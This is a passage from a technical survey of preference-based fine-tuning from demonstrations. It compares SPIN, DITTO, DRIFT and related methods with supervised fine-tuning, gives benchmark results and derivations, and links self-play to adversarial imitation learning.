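- 10% pair a newer policy's sample with an older policy's, with the newer one as the positive ("intermodel").

Seven demonstrations with four sets of samples yield 280 pairs that include a demonstration and 4,200 intermodel pairs that don't. Replaying earlier samples keeps lowering the probability of old mistakes after they disappear from the current samples. The intermodel pairs are based on the assumption that the policy improves with every round. Shaikh and colleagues say that this isn't guaranteed, and in one of their tests performance fell by 3.4% from the first round to the second.

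### The tests with authors and users

The main benchmark used texts by ten journalists and by ten students writing emails and posts about controversial topics. For each author, Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B Instruct on seven texts. GPT-4 then compared two generated texts with a real one by the author and picked the generated text that was more similar. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won against the others, so the figures depend on which methods were included.

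| Method | Students | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, examples in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

DITTO's average of 77.1% was about 12 points above SFT's and 20 above SPIN's. With so few demonstrations, SPIN did worse than plain SFT. The results varied between authors. Among the students, DITTO was clearly the best method for only half, and its overall lead over GPT-4 with examples wasn't statistically significant.

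The test set had only two or three texts per author, and the grader, GPT-4, made mistakes. When it chose between a text by the right student and one by another student, it was correct about 82% of the time. It distinguished people's writing from its own default style with 98.8% accuracy, but the differences between DITTO and SFT are subtler.

A study with 16 people used their judgments instead of the automatic grader. Each participant wrote four example emails, two for each of two tasks, and could start from a GPT-4 draft. They then compared emails from the different methods on two new tasks, without knowing which method produced each one. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5%, GPT-4 with examples 51.6%, GPT-4 with prompts the participants had refined themselves 46.9%, and GPT-4 without examples 27.3%.

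Each method appeared in 128 of the 320 judgments. DITTO won 88 of its comparisons and SFT won 71, but only 32 judgments compared the two directly. Shaikh and colleagues report that DITTO's lead over every other method was significant, but each email appeared in several comparisons, so the judgments weren't fully independent. The participants came from Twitter, and many were doctoral students used to prompting language models.

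Demonstrations also seem to take less effort than labelling pairs, though the evidence comes from a single person. One of the paper's authors wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of Mistral's responses. DPO on the 500 pairs performed much worse than DITTO on the four demonstrations. Even with 500 pairs from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, DPO did not match DITTO.

DITTO takes about 15 minutes to train on seven demonstrations, compared with 2 minutes for SFT. It also makes models lose other skills. Some began to answer programming requests by saying they had no idea how to write code. Because DITTO trained only a small set of added weights, Shaikh and colleagues could remove the problem by switching those weights off for unrelated requests.

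### What the fresh negatives contribute

Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed one part of DITTO at a time and tested the results on the ten students.

| Version of DITTO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| Without intermodel pairs | 68.1% |
| Without replay | 63.6% |
| All negatives sampled at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

Sampling all the negatives at the start lowered performance by 12.8 points, with the demonstrations and the reference model unchanged. This is better evidence for fresh negatives than the experiments in which a judge ranks the policy's samples, because the positives also improve in those experiments. But when all samples come from one policy, there are also no older samples to replay and no newer samples to rank above older ones. The drop therefore measures the full effect of repeated sampling, not only the effect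 of matching the negatives to the current policy.

SPIN's results are consistent with DITTO's. When Chen and colleagues trained for more passes on the first round's negatives, scores levelled off below those of the second round. But the second round also updated the reference model and doubled the number of pairs. DITTO's test did neither, so it is the cleaner comparison, though far smaller.

Using ten model samples per demonstration as negatives, instead of two, improved DITTO's performance by about 21%, but using more than ten added little. Training for four rounds instead of one improved performance by about 31%, but performance declined after six rounds, probably because the model overfitted.

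### Why the two methods treat the reference model differently

Updating the reference model hurt DITTO's performance more than any other change, yet SPIN updates it every round. SPIN has 50,000 demonstrations, which describe the distribution it aims to match fairly well, and a frozen reference model would keep the policy near its starting point. DITTO has only seven demonstrations, so a policy that matched them as closely as possible would just reproduce those seven texts.

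Shaikh and colleagues suspect that updating the reference model causes overfitting, and the DPO weight may explain why. The weight shrinks as training raises the demonstration's probability relative to the negative's, measured from the reference model. Suppose that after one round, a demonstration's log-probability has risen by 20 and a typical negative's has fallen by 20. With DITTO's β of 0.05, the margin is 0.05 × 40 = 2 and the weight is 0.12. Updating the reference model resets the margin to zero and the weight to 0.5, so training pushes the same demonstration about four times as hard as it did just before the update. Kim and colleagues' REBEL runs deteriorated in a similar way when each round measured changes from the previous one.

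Repetition makes this worse for a small dataset. DITTO uses each demonstration roughly 120 times over a whole run, compared with about 14 times for SPIN.

A frozen reference model also moves the stopping point. If training uses only pairs of demonstrations and current samples, the policy that no longer changes is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

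The resulting policy is a blend of the expert and the reference model. At β = 0.05, the expert's exponent is about 0.95 and the reference model's is about 0.05, so the policy would still be very close to the demonstrations. DITTO depends at least as much on stopping early as on the frozen reference model.

### When the expert's response isn't better

DITTO justifies its labels on the grounds that the expert has the highest reward on average. Shaikh and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee the expert's response is better in every pair. Suppose the rewards of the expert's and the policy's responses are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the expert's average is higher by 1. The policy's response is then better in 24% of pairs. If the averages are equal, it is better in half of them, but the loss still treats it as worse every time.

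How often this happens depends on the policy. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested DITTO on the same two collections of texts, keeping only the writers whose style GPT-4o identified most reliably. GPT-4o compared DITTO's output with the writer's own text and judged which was closer in style to the writer's other texts. It chose DITTO's output 25% of the time for the students and 10% for the journalists. The assumption therefore held for most pairs, even at the end of training.

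The assumption that demonstrations are better than the model's own responses did not hold for a stronger model. The same paper proposes TICL, which leaves the model unchanged and adds its failed attempts to the prompt, with explanations of what is wrong with them. With TICL, Claude 3 Sonnet beat the students' own texts 54.5% of the time and the journalists' 57% of the time. If these outputs were used as negatives, more than half of the labels would be wrong according to the judge. TICL guards against this by having the model first check whether an attempt is as good as the user's text and discard it as a negative if it is.

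TICL's outputs also beat DITTO's in 77% of comparisons on average, but this is weak evidence that TICL is the better method. DITTO used Mistral 7B, and Claude already beat DITTO in 74% and 86.5% of comparisons with only a few examples in its prompt.

SPIN can penalize correct responses, which is easy to see in tasks such as writing spreadsheet formulas. In *FormulaSPIN*, Xie (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write these formulas from plain-language requests. `SUM(A1:A5)` and `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5` give the same result, but SPIN penalizes whichever one the demonstration doesn't use. Another demonstration may use the other form, so training can raise the probability of a formula in one example and lower it in another.

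Xie's remedy is to run both the demonstrated formula and the model's, and compare their results. Negatives that match the demonstration exactly or fail to run get no weight. Among the rest, those with the wrong result get full weight, while correct formulas in a different form each get 0.25 times their share of this group, or 0.05 at a 20% share and 0.2 at 80%. Training therefore concentrates on errors first and on style later. The model produced the demonstrated formula 74.9% of the time and a formula with the right result 87.1% of the time, gains of 6.7 and 6.0 points over SFT. However, running the formulas amounts to using a judge, and open-ended writing has no judge that is as easy to run.

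### Training only on the differences

A response can also be partly right. Before computing the loss, *DRIFT* (Liao, Song and Lu, 2026) removes the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the demonstration and the model's response, even if other tokens come in between. If the demonstration is "Anna will bring the cake on Friday" and the model writes "Anna will bring the drinks on Sunday", only "cake" and "Friday" remain from the demonstration and "drinks" and "Sunday" from the response.

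If both responses open with the same words, those words don't affect the ordinary loss, because their terms cancel. Once the responses diverge, their contexts differ, so even a shared word such as "on" affects the loss. In a long summary, such words can outnumber the errors. DRIFT adds a second loss that rewards the model for giving each word of the demonstration a high probability somewhere in its output, even if it is in the wrong place.

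Liao and colleagues trained on 82,000 summaries in Chinese and English and measured ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with the reference summary. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 44.00 after one pass of SFT and 43.71 after two.

| Training after SFT | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, new negatives each round | 47.29 | 48.35 | 48.60 | 48.74 |
| DRIFT, more passes over the first negatives | 47.29 | 47.43 | 47.45 | 47.29 |
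| SPIN, new negatives each round | 46.03 | 46.14 | 46.11 | 44.86 |

SPIN lost most of its gain in the fourth round. *SPACE* (2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) propose fixes for this kind of instability. Removing the masking from DRIFT lowered its first-round score by less than a point, to 46.49, and removing the second loss lowered it to 46.99.

The first two rows also test fresh negatives with fixed positives, on a much larger dataset than DITTO's. Extra passes over the old negatives had added nothing by the end, while new negatives added 1.45 points, although the new rounds also updated the reference model. ROUGE-1 measures how closely a summary's words match the demonstration's, and DRIFT's second loss directly trains the model to use those words. Higher scores therefore show closer imitation but not necessarily better summaries.

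To learn one user's style, *CARD* (2026) pairs the user's real text with a negative generated from the same prompt by a model tuned to a group of similar users. Both responses cover the same subject in a similar manner, so they differ mostly in the individual's own style. The group model is frozen, though, so the negatives don't change as the policy learns.

### Surpassing the demonstrator

Chen and colleagues accept the expert as a ceiling, but Shaikh and colleagues argue that DITTO can exceed it. Let $J(\pi)$ be the RLHF objective (average reward minus the KL penalty), $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest $J$, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that DITTO produces. They prove that $\hat\pi$ has a higher average reward than the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}_E$ if

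$$J(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[r]\;>\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The left side is the best achievable objective minus the demonstrations' average reward. The right side is small or negative when the trained model is closer to the best policy than to the reference model. Roughly, a policy better than the expert has to exist, and training has to get close to it.

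The condition follows from rearranging the definitions, and it holds exactly when the trained policy beats the demonstrations. It therefore gives no independent reason to expect DITTO to beat them. Checking the condition would require knowing the true reward, which DITTO does not have access to.

It also conflicts with the assumption behind the labels. Shaikh and colleagues define the expert as the policy with the highest average reward, so no policy can surpass that average. The condition can hold only if the particular demonstrations fall below the expert's usual standard or the expert isn't optimal. In either case, some of the policy's responses may be better than the demonstrations, but DITTO would still label them as worse.

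The intermodel pairs might let a model surpass the demonstrations. They rank responses from newer policies above those from older ones, so a model could learn the direction of improvement and continue past the demonstrations. Earlier work in robotics and games used similar rankings to outperform demonstrators. In DITTO, these pairs make up a tenth of each batch, and leaving them out lowers performance by 2 points. DITTO's benchmark can't test whether a model can surpass the demonstrations, because the goal is to write like a particular person and that person's own text is the standard.

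## When the method differs from supervised fine-tuning

SPIN, DITTO and DRIFT all scored higher than SFT on the same demonstrations. Yet Pan and colleagues prove that training a policy to prefer demonstrations over its own fresh samples approximates SFT. Their proof assumes that every negative comes from the current policy and that the policy has moved little from the reference model, but neither assumption holds in real training runs.

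### Why fresh negatives cancel out

The proof rests on the fact that a policy's probabilities sum to one. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the gradient of the log-probability is therefore zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

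Suppose a policy gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Raising A's logit changes A's log-probability at a rate of 0.4 and B's at a rate of −0.6. The average rate over the policy's samples is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

Now suppose the demonstration is A. SFT pushes A's logit up with a strength of 0.4. In a pair, the push is the demonstration's rate minus the negative's. When the policy samples A as the negative, the two rates cancel and the logit doesn't change. When it samples B, the push is 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1. Since the policy samples B 40% of the time, the average push is 0.4, the same as in SFT. The individual steps are noisier than SFT's, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* traces instability in SPIN to pairs whose two responses are identical.

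This calculation gives every pair the same weight, but the DPO weight $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ varies. Near zero, σ is almost a straight line, $\sigma(z)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$. The constant ½ leaves half the SFT gradient, multiplied by β. The $z/4$ part expands into four products of an implicit reward and a gradient:

- The demonstration's reward times the negative's gradient averages to zero, because the two responses are independent.
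- The negative's reward times its own gradient doesn't cancel, because both depend on the same response. It averages to β times the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model.
- The two products that contain the demonstration's gradient only change how much weight the demonstration gets.

With $\Delta(y)$ again standing for the change in log-probability since the reference model, the whole gradient is approximately

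$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\Big[\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac{\beta}{4}\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\Delta(y_w)\big)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\Big]+\tfrac{\beta^2}{4}\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For small β, Pan and colleagues drop the correction to the weight, which gives their Theorem 4.5:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

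The formula omits a correction of the same order in β as the KL penalty it keeps, so it is only a rough guide to the penalty's effect. It does show that, on average, fresh negatives pull the policy towards the reference model and provide no separate signal about the policy's mistakes. At β = 0.1, this pull has a weight of only 0.05 relative to the SFT loss.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) had already proved an exact version. It replaces DPO's curved loss with a linear one, so the weight stays constant and the average update equals SFT's for any model. Chen and colleagues had rejected a linear loss for SPIN because training could reduce it without limit, but that problem comes from reusing old negatives.

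Training against model-generated negatives predates language-model fine-tuning. *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (2014) studies noise-contrastive estimation, in which a model learns to tell real data from noise. If the noise comes from a copy of the model updated at every step, the expected gradient is half that of maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT. The loss stays constant because the model and the noise have the same distribution. DPO behaves the same way if the reference model is updated at every step. Its loss on fresh pairs then stays at 0.693 even while the policy improves.

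### The test on an 8-billion-parameter model

Pan and colleagues tested their theorem on the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3. They used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. For each prompt, they used the available response that a reward model scored highest as the demonstration.

The table compares continued SFT on these responses with two versions of DPO that use them as positives. One uses fresh samples as negatives, and the other uses the lowest-scoring existing responses. AlpacaEval figures are length-adjusted win rates, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Each figure is an average of three runs.

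| Prompts | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Continued SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2 | DPO, fresh negatives | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| Open Assistant 2 | DPO, lowest-scoring negatives | 20.9 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 48.4 | 78.4 |
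| UltraFeedback | Continued SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO, fresh negatives | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO, lowest-scoring negatives | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

SFT alone produced 93% of the AlpacaEval gain from DPO with fresh negatives when trained on UltraFeedback, and 95% when trained on Open Assistant 2. Pan and colleagues call the two methods nearly identical, but DPO with fresh negatives led on nine of the ten scores, by up to 1.8 points. The paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. The optimizer settings also differed, and the peak learning rate for SFT was twice that for DPO. The test supports the view that the two methods perform about equally well, but it can't rule out a small benefit from fresh negatives.

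Training with the lowest-scoring negatives also beat SFT on nine of the ten scores, by up to 5.1 points. A reward model had rated those responses as poor, and the demonstrations don't contain that information. The equivalence with SFT therefore applies to fresh, unrated negatives, not to negatives in general.

### Where the approximation fails

The straight-line approximation holds only when β times the change in log-probability is small, so a small β alone isn't enough. Suppose training has raised a demonstration's log-probability by 30 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and left the negative's unchanged. At β = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to σ(−3), or about 0.05, but the straight line gives −0.25, which would push the demonstration's probability down. At β = 0.03, the approximation still works: the true weight is 0.29 and the line gives 0.275.

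A 300-token demonstration gains 30 nats of log-probability when each token becomes only about 10% more probable. Unlike SFT, DPO then almost stops raising that demonstration's probability and concentrates on demonstrations the policy has learned less well. Because changes in log-probability add up over tokens, long demonstrations tend to lose their weight in the gradient sooner than short ones.

Pan and colleagues expect the correction to go the other way, arguing that the negatives probably have the higher implicit reward because the policy generated them, and that the weight is therefore likely to exceed one half. But because the loss function is convex, the loss on fresh pairs can fall below 0.693, its value at the start of training, only if the demonstrations have the higher implicit reward on average.

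When the negatives are stale, their contribution to the gradient no longer averages to zero. Suppose they were sampled when the policy gave A and B equally often, and the policy now gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. The derivative of a sample's log-probability with respect to A's logit, averaged over the old samples, is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1. Training lowers the log-probability of negatives, which reverses the sign and pushes A's logit up by 0.1. If the expert also answers 60/40, SFT would stop here, but the old negatives keep pushing the policy further toward A.

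SPIN and DITTO both use some stale negatives, so both include this extra push. The theorem does not cover DITTO's intermodel pairs, which contain no demonstration.

Sampling at a temperature below 1 can also break the cancellation. Developers often do this, and it makes common responses even more common. Pan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 to generate on-policy responses for a different experiment. At 0.6, a 60/40 policy produces A about 66% of the time, so A appears too often among the negatives and training pushes it down too much. With a 60/40 expert and a very small β, the policy would settle near 56/44.

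With only a few demonstrations, the theorem may hold only for the first training steps, because DITTO's many passes over the same texts can raise their log-probabilities far beyond the range where the approximation works. After that, the shrinking weight and the frozen reference model determine much of the result.

### Negatives from a fixed source

Pan and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 covers negatives that come from an unchanging distribution $\pi_l$. Take any two responses $a$ and $b$ to a prompt. If the expert's responses follow $\pi_{\text{data}}$ and the two sides of each pair are independent, then $a$ appears as the positive against $b$ with probability $\pi_{\text{data}}(a)\,\pi_l(b)$. The reverse pair appears with probability $\pi_{\text{data}}(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. DPO fits these frequencies as if they were the results of comparisons, so at the minimum of the loss

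$$\beta\,\Delta(a)-\beta\,\Delta(b)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

A single policy satisfies this equation for every pair of responses at once:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula for a SPIN round is the special case in which the reference model supplies the negatives. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, the expert gives A 60% of the time, and β is 0.1. The factor for A is (0.6/0.5)¹⁰, or about 6.2, and the factor for B is (0.4/0.5)¹⁰, or about 0.11. After rescaling, the policy trained to the optimum gives A about 98% of the time and B about 2%, a much stronger preference for A than the expert's.

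At β = 1, the exponent is 1 and the policy matches the expert's 60/40 split exactly. Fresh negatives would also have avoided most of the distortion, giving about 59/41 with the same frozen reference model and β = 0.1.

The method can amplify rare habits even more. Suppose the expert uses a phrase in 3% of responses and the reference model uses it in 1%. If they differ in no other way, the formula at β = 0.1 implies that the phrase will appear in more than 99% of the policy's responses.

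*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) finds the same arithmetic in labelled preferences. If 80% of people prefer one response and 20% another, the optimal RLHF or DPO policy at β = 0.1 gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time, assuming the reference model favours neither. The paper attributes this to the KL penalty, which uses a single setting to control both the policy's variety and its closeness to the reference model.

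Slocum and colleagues propose separate settings for variety and for closeness to the reference model. When the variety setting is 1 and the reference model favours neither response, the policy gives each response as often as people prefer it. In experiments with Mistral 7B, however, a setting between this and standard DPO worked best. They suggest that noisy labels may be one reason, because exaggerating the majority's preference then filters out labelling errors, as a majority vote would.

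The same is true of demonstrations. Going from 60/40 to 98/2 destroys variety the expert had if A and B are two styles of greeting, but it makes the policy more accurate than the expert if A is the correct answer to a mathematics problem and B is a mistake. Under Pan and colleagues' formula, this can happen whenever the expert makes a mistake less often than the source of the negatives does, although they consider it unreasonable to expect responses much better than the chosen ones.

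Losing variety can also lower accuracy when a model gets several attempts at a problem. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. A policy that always chooses constructions will fail every attempt at a problem that needs coordinates.

### Why negatives have beaten SFT

These formulas suggest why the first round of SPIN raised the six-test average, while another pass of SFT lowered it. When the round begins, the negatives are fresh and the reference model equals the policy, so the average update should point in the same direction as SFT's. Different training settings could account for some of the gap in results. Apart from that, SPIN's gain must come later in the round, as the negatives go stale and push the policy past the point where SFT would stop.

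That explanation fits the large improvement in school mathematics, where exaggerating the expert's tendency to be right would help. If it is correct, refreshing SPIN's negatives at every step should remove most of the advantage over SFT, which would be a way to test it. But the explanation is incomplete, because in DITTO both refreshing the negatives and replaying old ones improved results. Mixing the two may work best, with old negatives continuing to push the policy away from its earlier outputs and new ones limiting how far it overshoots.

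With small datasets, DPO may help more by limiting how far the policy drifts than by overshooting. A model trained with SFT on seven texts soon memorizes them, while DPO's shrinking gradient weight and frozen reference model limit drift. If that is the main benefit, SFT with a KL penalty and careful early stopping might achieve much of it. The comparisons in the SPIN and DITTO papers, like that of Pan and colleagues, used SFT without a KL penalty.

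The policy's samples contain no new information about the expert, so such information can't explain the difference from SFT. Swamy and colleagues make a similar point about preference data, that sampling from a policy can't create new human judgments. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that SFT on tokens is equivalent to a method of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. An SFT model therefore already contains an implicit reward for each token, so the difference isn't simply that SFT copies text while pairs teach a reward.

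### Experts the policy can't reproduce

SFT can also fall short because the model cannot match the expert's behavior. Theorists call an expert realizable if some setting of the model's parameters would reproduce the expert's distribution of responses. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue that realizability largely determines whether a model benefits from an expert's feedback on its own responses.

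To create a realizable expert, they trained a copy of each starting model with reinforcement learning and used its answers as demonstrations. They did this for Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and for two sets of mathematics problems. Models trained with SFT on those answers matched the expert. They also tried on-policy distillation, in which the model generates responses and the expert supplies their probabilities, but it was no more accurate than SFT and no faster to train.

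SFT did much worse with demonstrations from other sources. On Countdown these were ground-truth solutions, and on GSM8K they came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. Each trained model performed much worse than its source. The sources differed in style as well as in realizability, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that demonstrations can be inefficient even if both the expert and the best available policy are always right. In their construction, each prompt has three possible answers. The expert nearly always gives one that the policy can't produce. With probability $1/C$, it gives another correct answer, which the policy can produce. The third answer is wrong, but the policy can produce that too. Even the best method of learning from $N$ demonstrations then has an expected shortfall in reward of at least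 the order of

$$\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{N}\right)$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies available to the model. If $C$ is 100, only one demonstration in a hundred shows the model an answer it could learn to give.

Sampling negatives from the policy wouldn't remove this limit, because the theorem covers any method that learns about the expert only from demonstrations. In the construction, nearly all the pairs compare the expert's out-of-reach answer with one of the policy's two answers. Both of the policy's answers count as worse, although one is correct. The expert's probabilities would show which one, since the expert sometimes gives the correct answer and never the wrong one.

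An expert's probabilities can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with policies that choose points on a plane and earn a reward for any point at height zero or above. The expert's points scatter around a centre two units to the left of the origin and two units above it. A policy that can move only up and down learns from the expert's probabilities to centre itself at height two, and earns the reward 97.7% of the time. A policy confined to the diagonal line where height equals horizontal position ends up centred at the origin and earns the reward only half the time, because moving up the line also takes it right, away from the expert.

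The general condition treats the expert's feedback as $\alpha$ times the reward plus a remainder that reflects other preferences, such as brevity. If a policy's feedback score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and its remainder exceeds that of the highest-reward available policy by at most $\delta$, then its reward is at most $(\varepsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ below the highest available. Feedback therefore works if the expert's other preferences are weak or if the policy can't act on them.

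Close imitation isn't always necessary for good performance. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The two models differed by 29 percentage points in how often they used the word "wait", but by only 5.5 points in accuracy.

### Learning a judge first

Swamy and colleagues compare RLHF with direct training on labelled preference pairs. They prove that, with exact optimization, the two produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards. But in practice, methods that first train a reward model and then use it to rank fresh samples tend to do better than direct training.

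They reproduced this advantage in summarizing Reddit posts with Pythia models. The reward model started from the same SFT model as offline DPO and learned from the same human preferences. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained with the same DPO loss and settings. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's across different amounts of preference data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely raised its win rate further, which counts against the idea that more samples simply make the optimization easier.

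Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Learning a simple reward model takes fewer examples, and training against it limits the search to policies that score well under some simple reward model, whereas direct training has to search among all policies. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

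The explanation also predicts when the advantage should disappear. When summaries were limited to two words, so that writing one was hardly more complex than judging one, the online version gained only about one point. It gained nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. To judge by that score, a model would need the information in each reference summary, and a model with that information could write the summaries out. Swamy and colleagues say their explanation has survived these tests but don't claim it is proven.

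If they are right, pairing demonstrations with model samples under the DPO loss misses this advantage, because the policy is also used as the reward model. In their experiments, reward models built from a policy's token probabilities were less accurate on unseen comparisons than separate reward models trained on the same data. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) formulates learning from demonstrations as a two-sided problem, in which a reward function is trained to separate the expert's responses from the policy's while the policy is trained to close the gap.

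## Imitation as a contest between a policy and a critic

Adversarial imitation learning, as researchers in robotics and control call it, trains a policy and a reward function against each other. The approach is older than language model fine-tuning. The reward function, or critic, learns to score the expert's responses above the policy's. The policy then learns to produce responses that score well, and the critic learns to detect other differences between the two. SPIN trains a model on demonstrations against samples from the model's previous round, without a separate critic. Comparing it with methods that have one helps explain why self-play fine-tuning can become unstable.

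### From apprenticeship learning to GAIL

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, write the contest as

$$\max_{r}\;\min_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\psi(r)$$

The critic chooses a reward $r$ that makes the expert's average score exceed the policy's by as much as possible, and the policy chooses its responses to close that gap. The term $\psi(r)$ penalizes extreme rewards, so the critic can't improve its objective just by inflating its scores.

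Suppose the expert gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, the policy gives each half the time, and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. The critic best separates the expert from the policy by giving +1 to A and −1 to B. The expert then averages 0.6 and the policy 0, so the policy can raise its average by giving A more often. If the policy always gives A, the critic does better to reverse the rewards, because only the expert now gives B. When the policy gives A 80% of the time, its average reward equals the expert's whatever rewards the critic chooses.

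Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced an early version, apprenticeship learning, in 2004. They described behaviour by a list of features and assumed the true reward was an unknown weighted sum of them. Their method finds the weights under which the expert most clearly outscores every policy found so far, trains a new policy to score well under those weights, and repeats. Eventually no weights separate the expert from the policies by much. Some mixture of the policies then has nearly the same average features as the expert. It therefore earns nearly the same true reward, even though the true weights remain unknown.

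In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network. The network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's.

### SPIN as its own critic

Li and colleagues derive SPIN by splitting each round of the contest into two steps. First, the critic finds the reward $r$ that best separates the expert's responses from those of the current policy $\pi_t$. Then the policy maximizes that reward minus β times its KL divergence from $\pi_t$. The second step has the same kind of exact solution that DPO uses:

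$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Every possible next policy therefore corresponds to a critic, so a single search finds both the best critic of this form and the next policy.

The choice of loss and penalty determines which measure of distance between policy and expert the contest minimizes.

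| Method | Loss on the gap in scores | Limit on the reward | Distance minimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN with a linear loss | Linear | A fixed bound in the proof, none in practice | Total variation |
| SPIN | Logistic | A fixed bound in the proof, none in practice | KL divergence |
| SPIF, by Li and colleagues | Linear | A penalty on squared rewards | χ² (chi-squared) divergence from an equal mixture of expert and policy |
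| GAIL | Linear | A different penalty | Jensen-Shannon divergence |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or 0.3 in the example with A and B. The second row uses the KL divergence from the expert to the policy, which SFT also minimizes. On this account, SPIN and SFT have the same goal but approach it differently.

The KL result holds only under conditions that SPIN's experiments didn't meet. Li and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the divergence to at most $1-1/\beta$ times its previous value if β is at least 1 and training minimizes the loss exactly. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1 in most rounds and stopped each round early.

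### Limiting the reward

SPIN's ideal reward for a response is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability to the policy's. This reward has no upper limit. If the expert gives an answer 10% of the time and the policy gives it once in a million attempts, the logarithm is 11.5, and if the policy never gives it, the reward is infinite.

SPIF, short for self-play imitation finetuning, sets targets for the reward. Let $\Delta_t(y)$ be the change in a response's log-probability since the start of the round. The main part of the loss is

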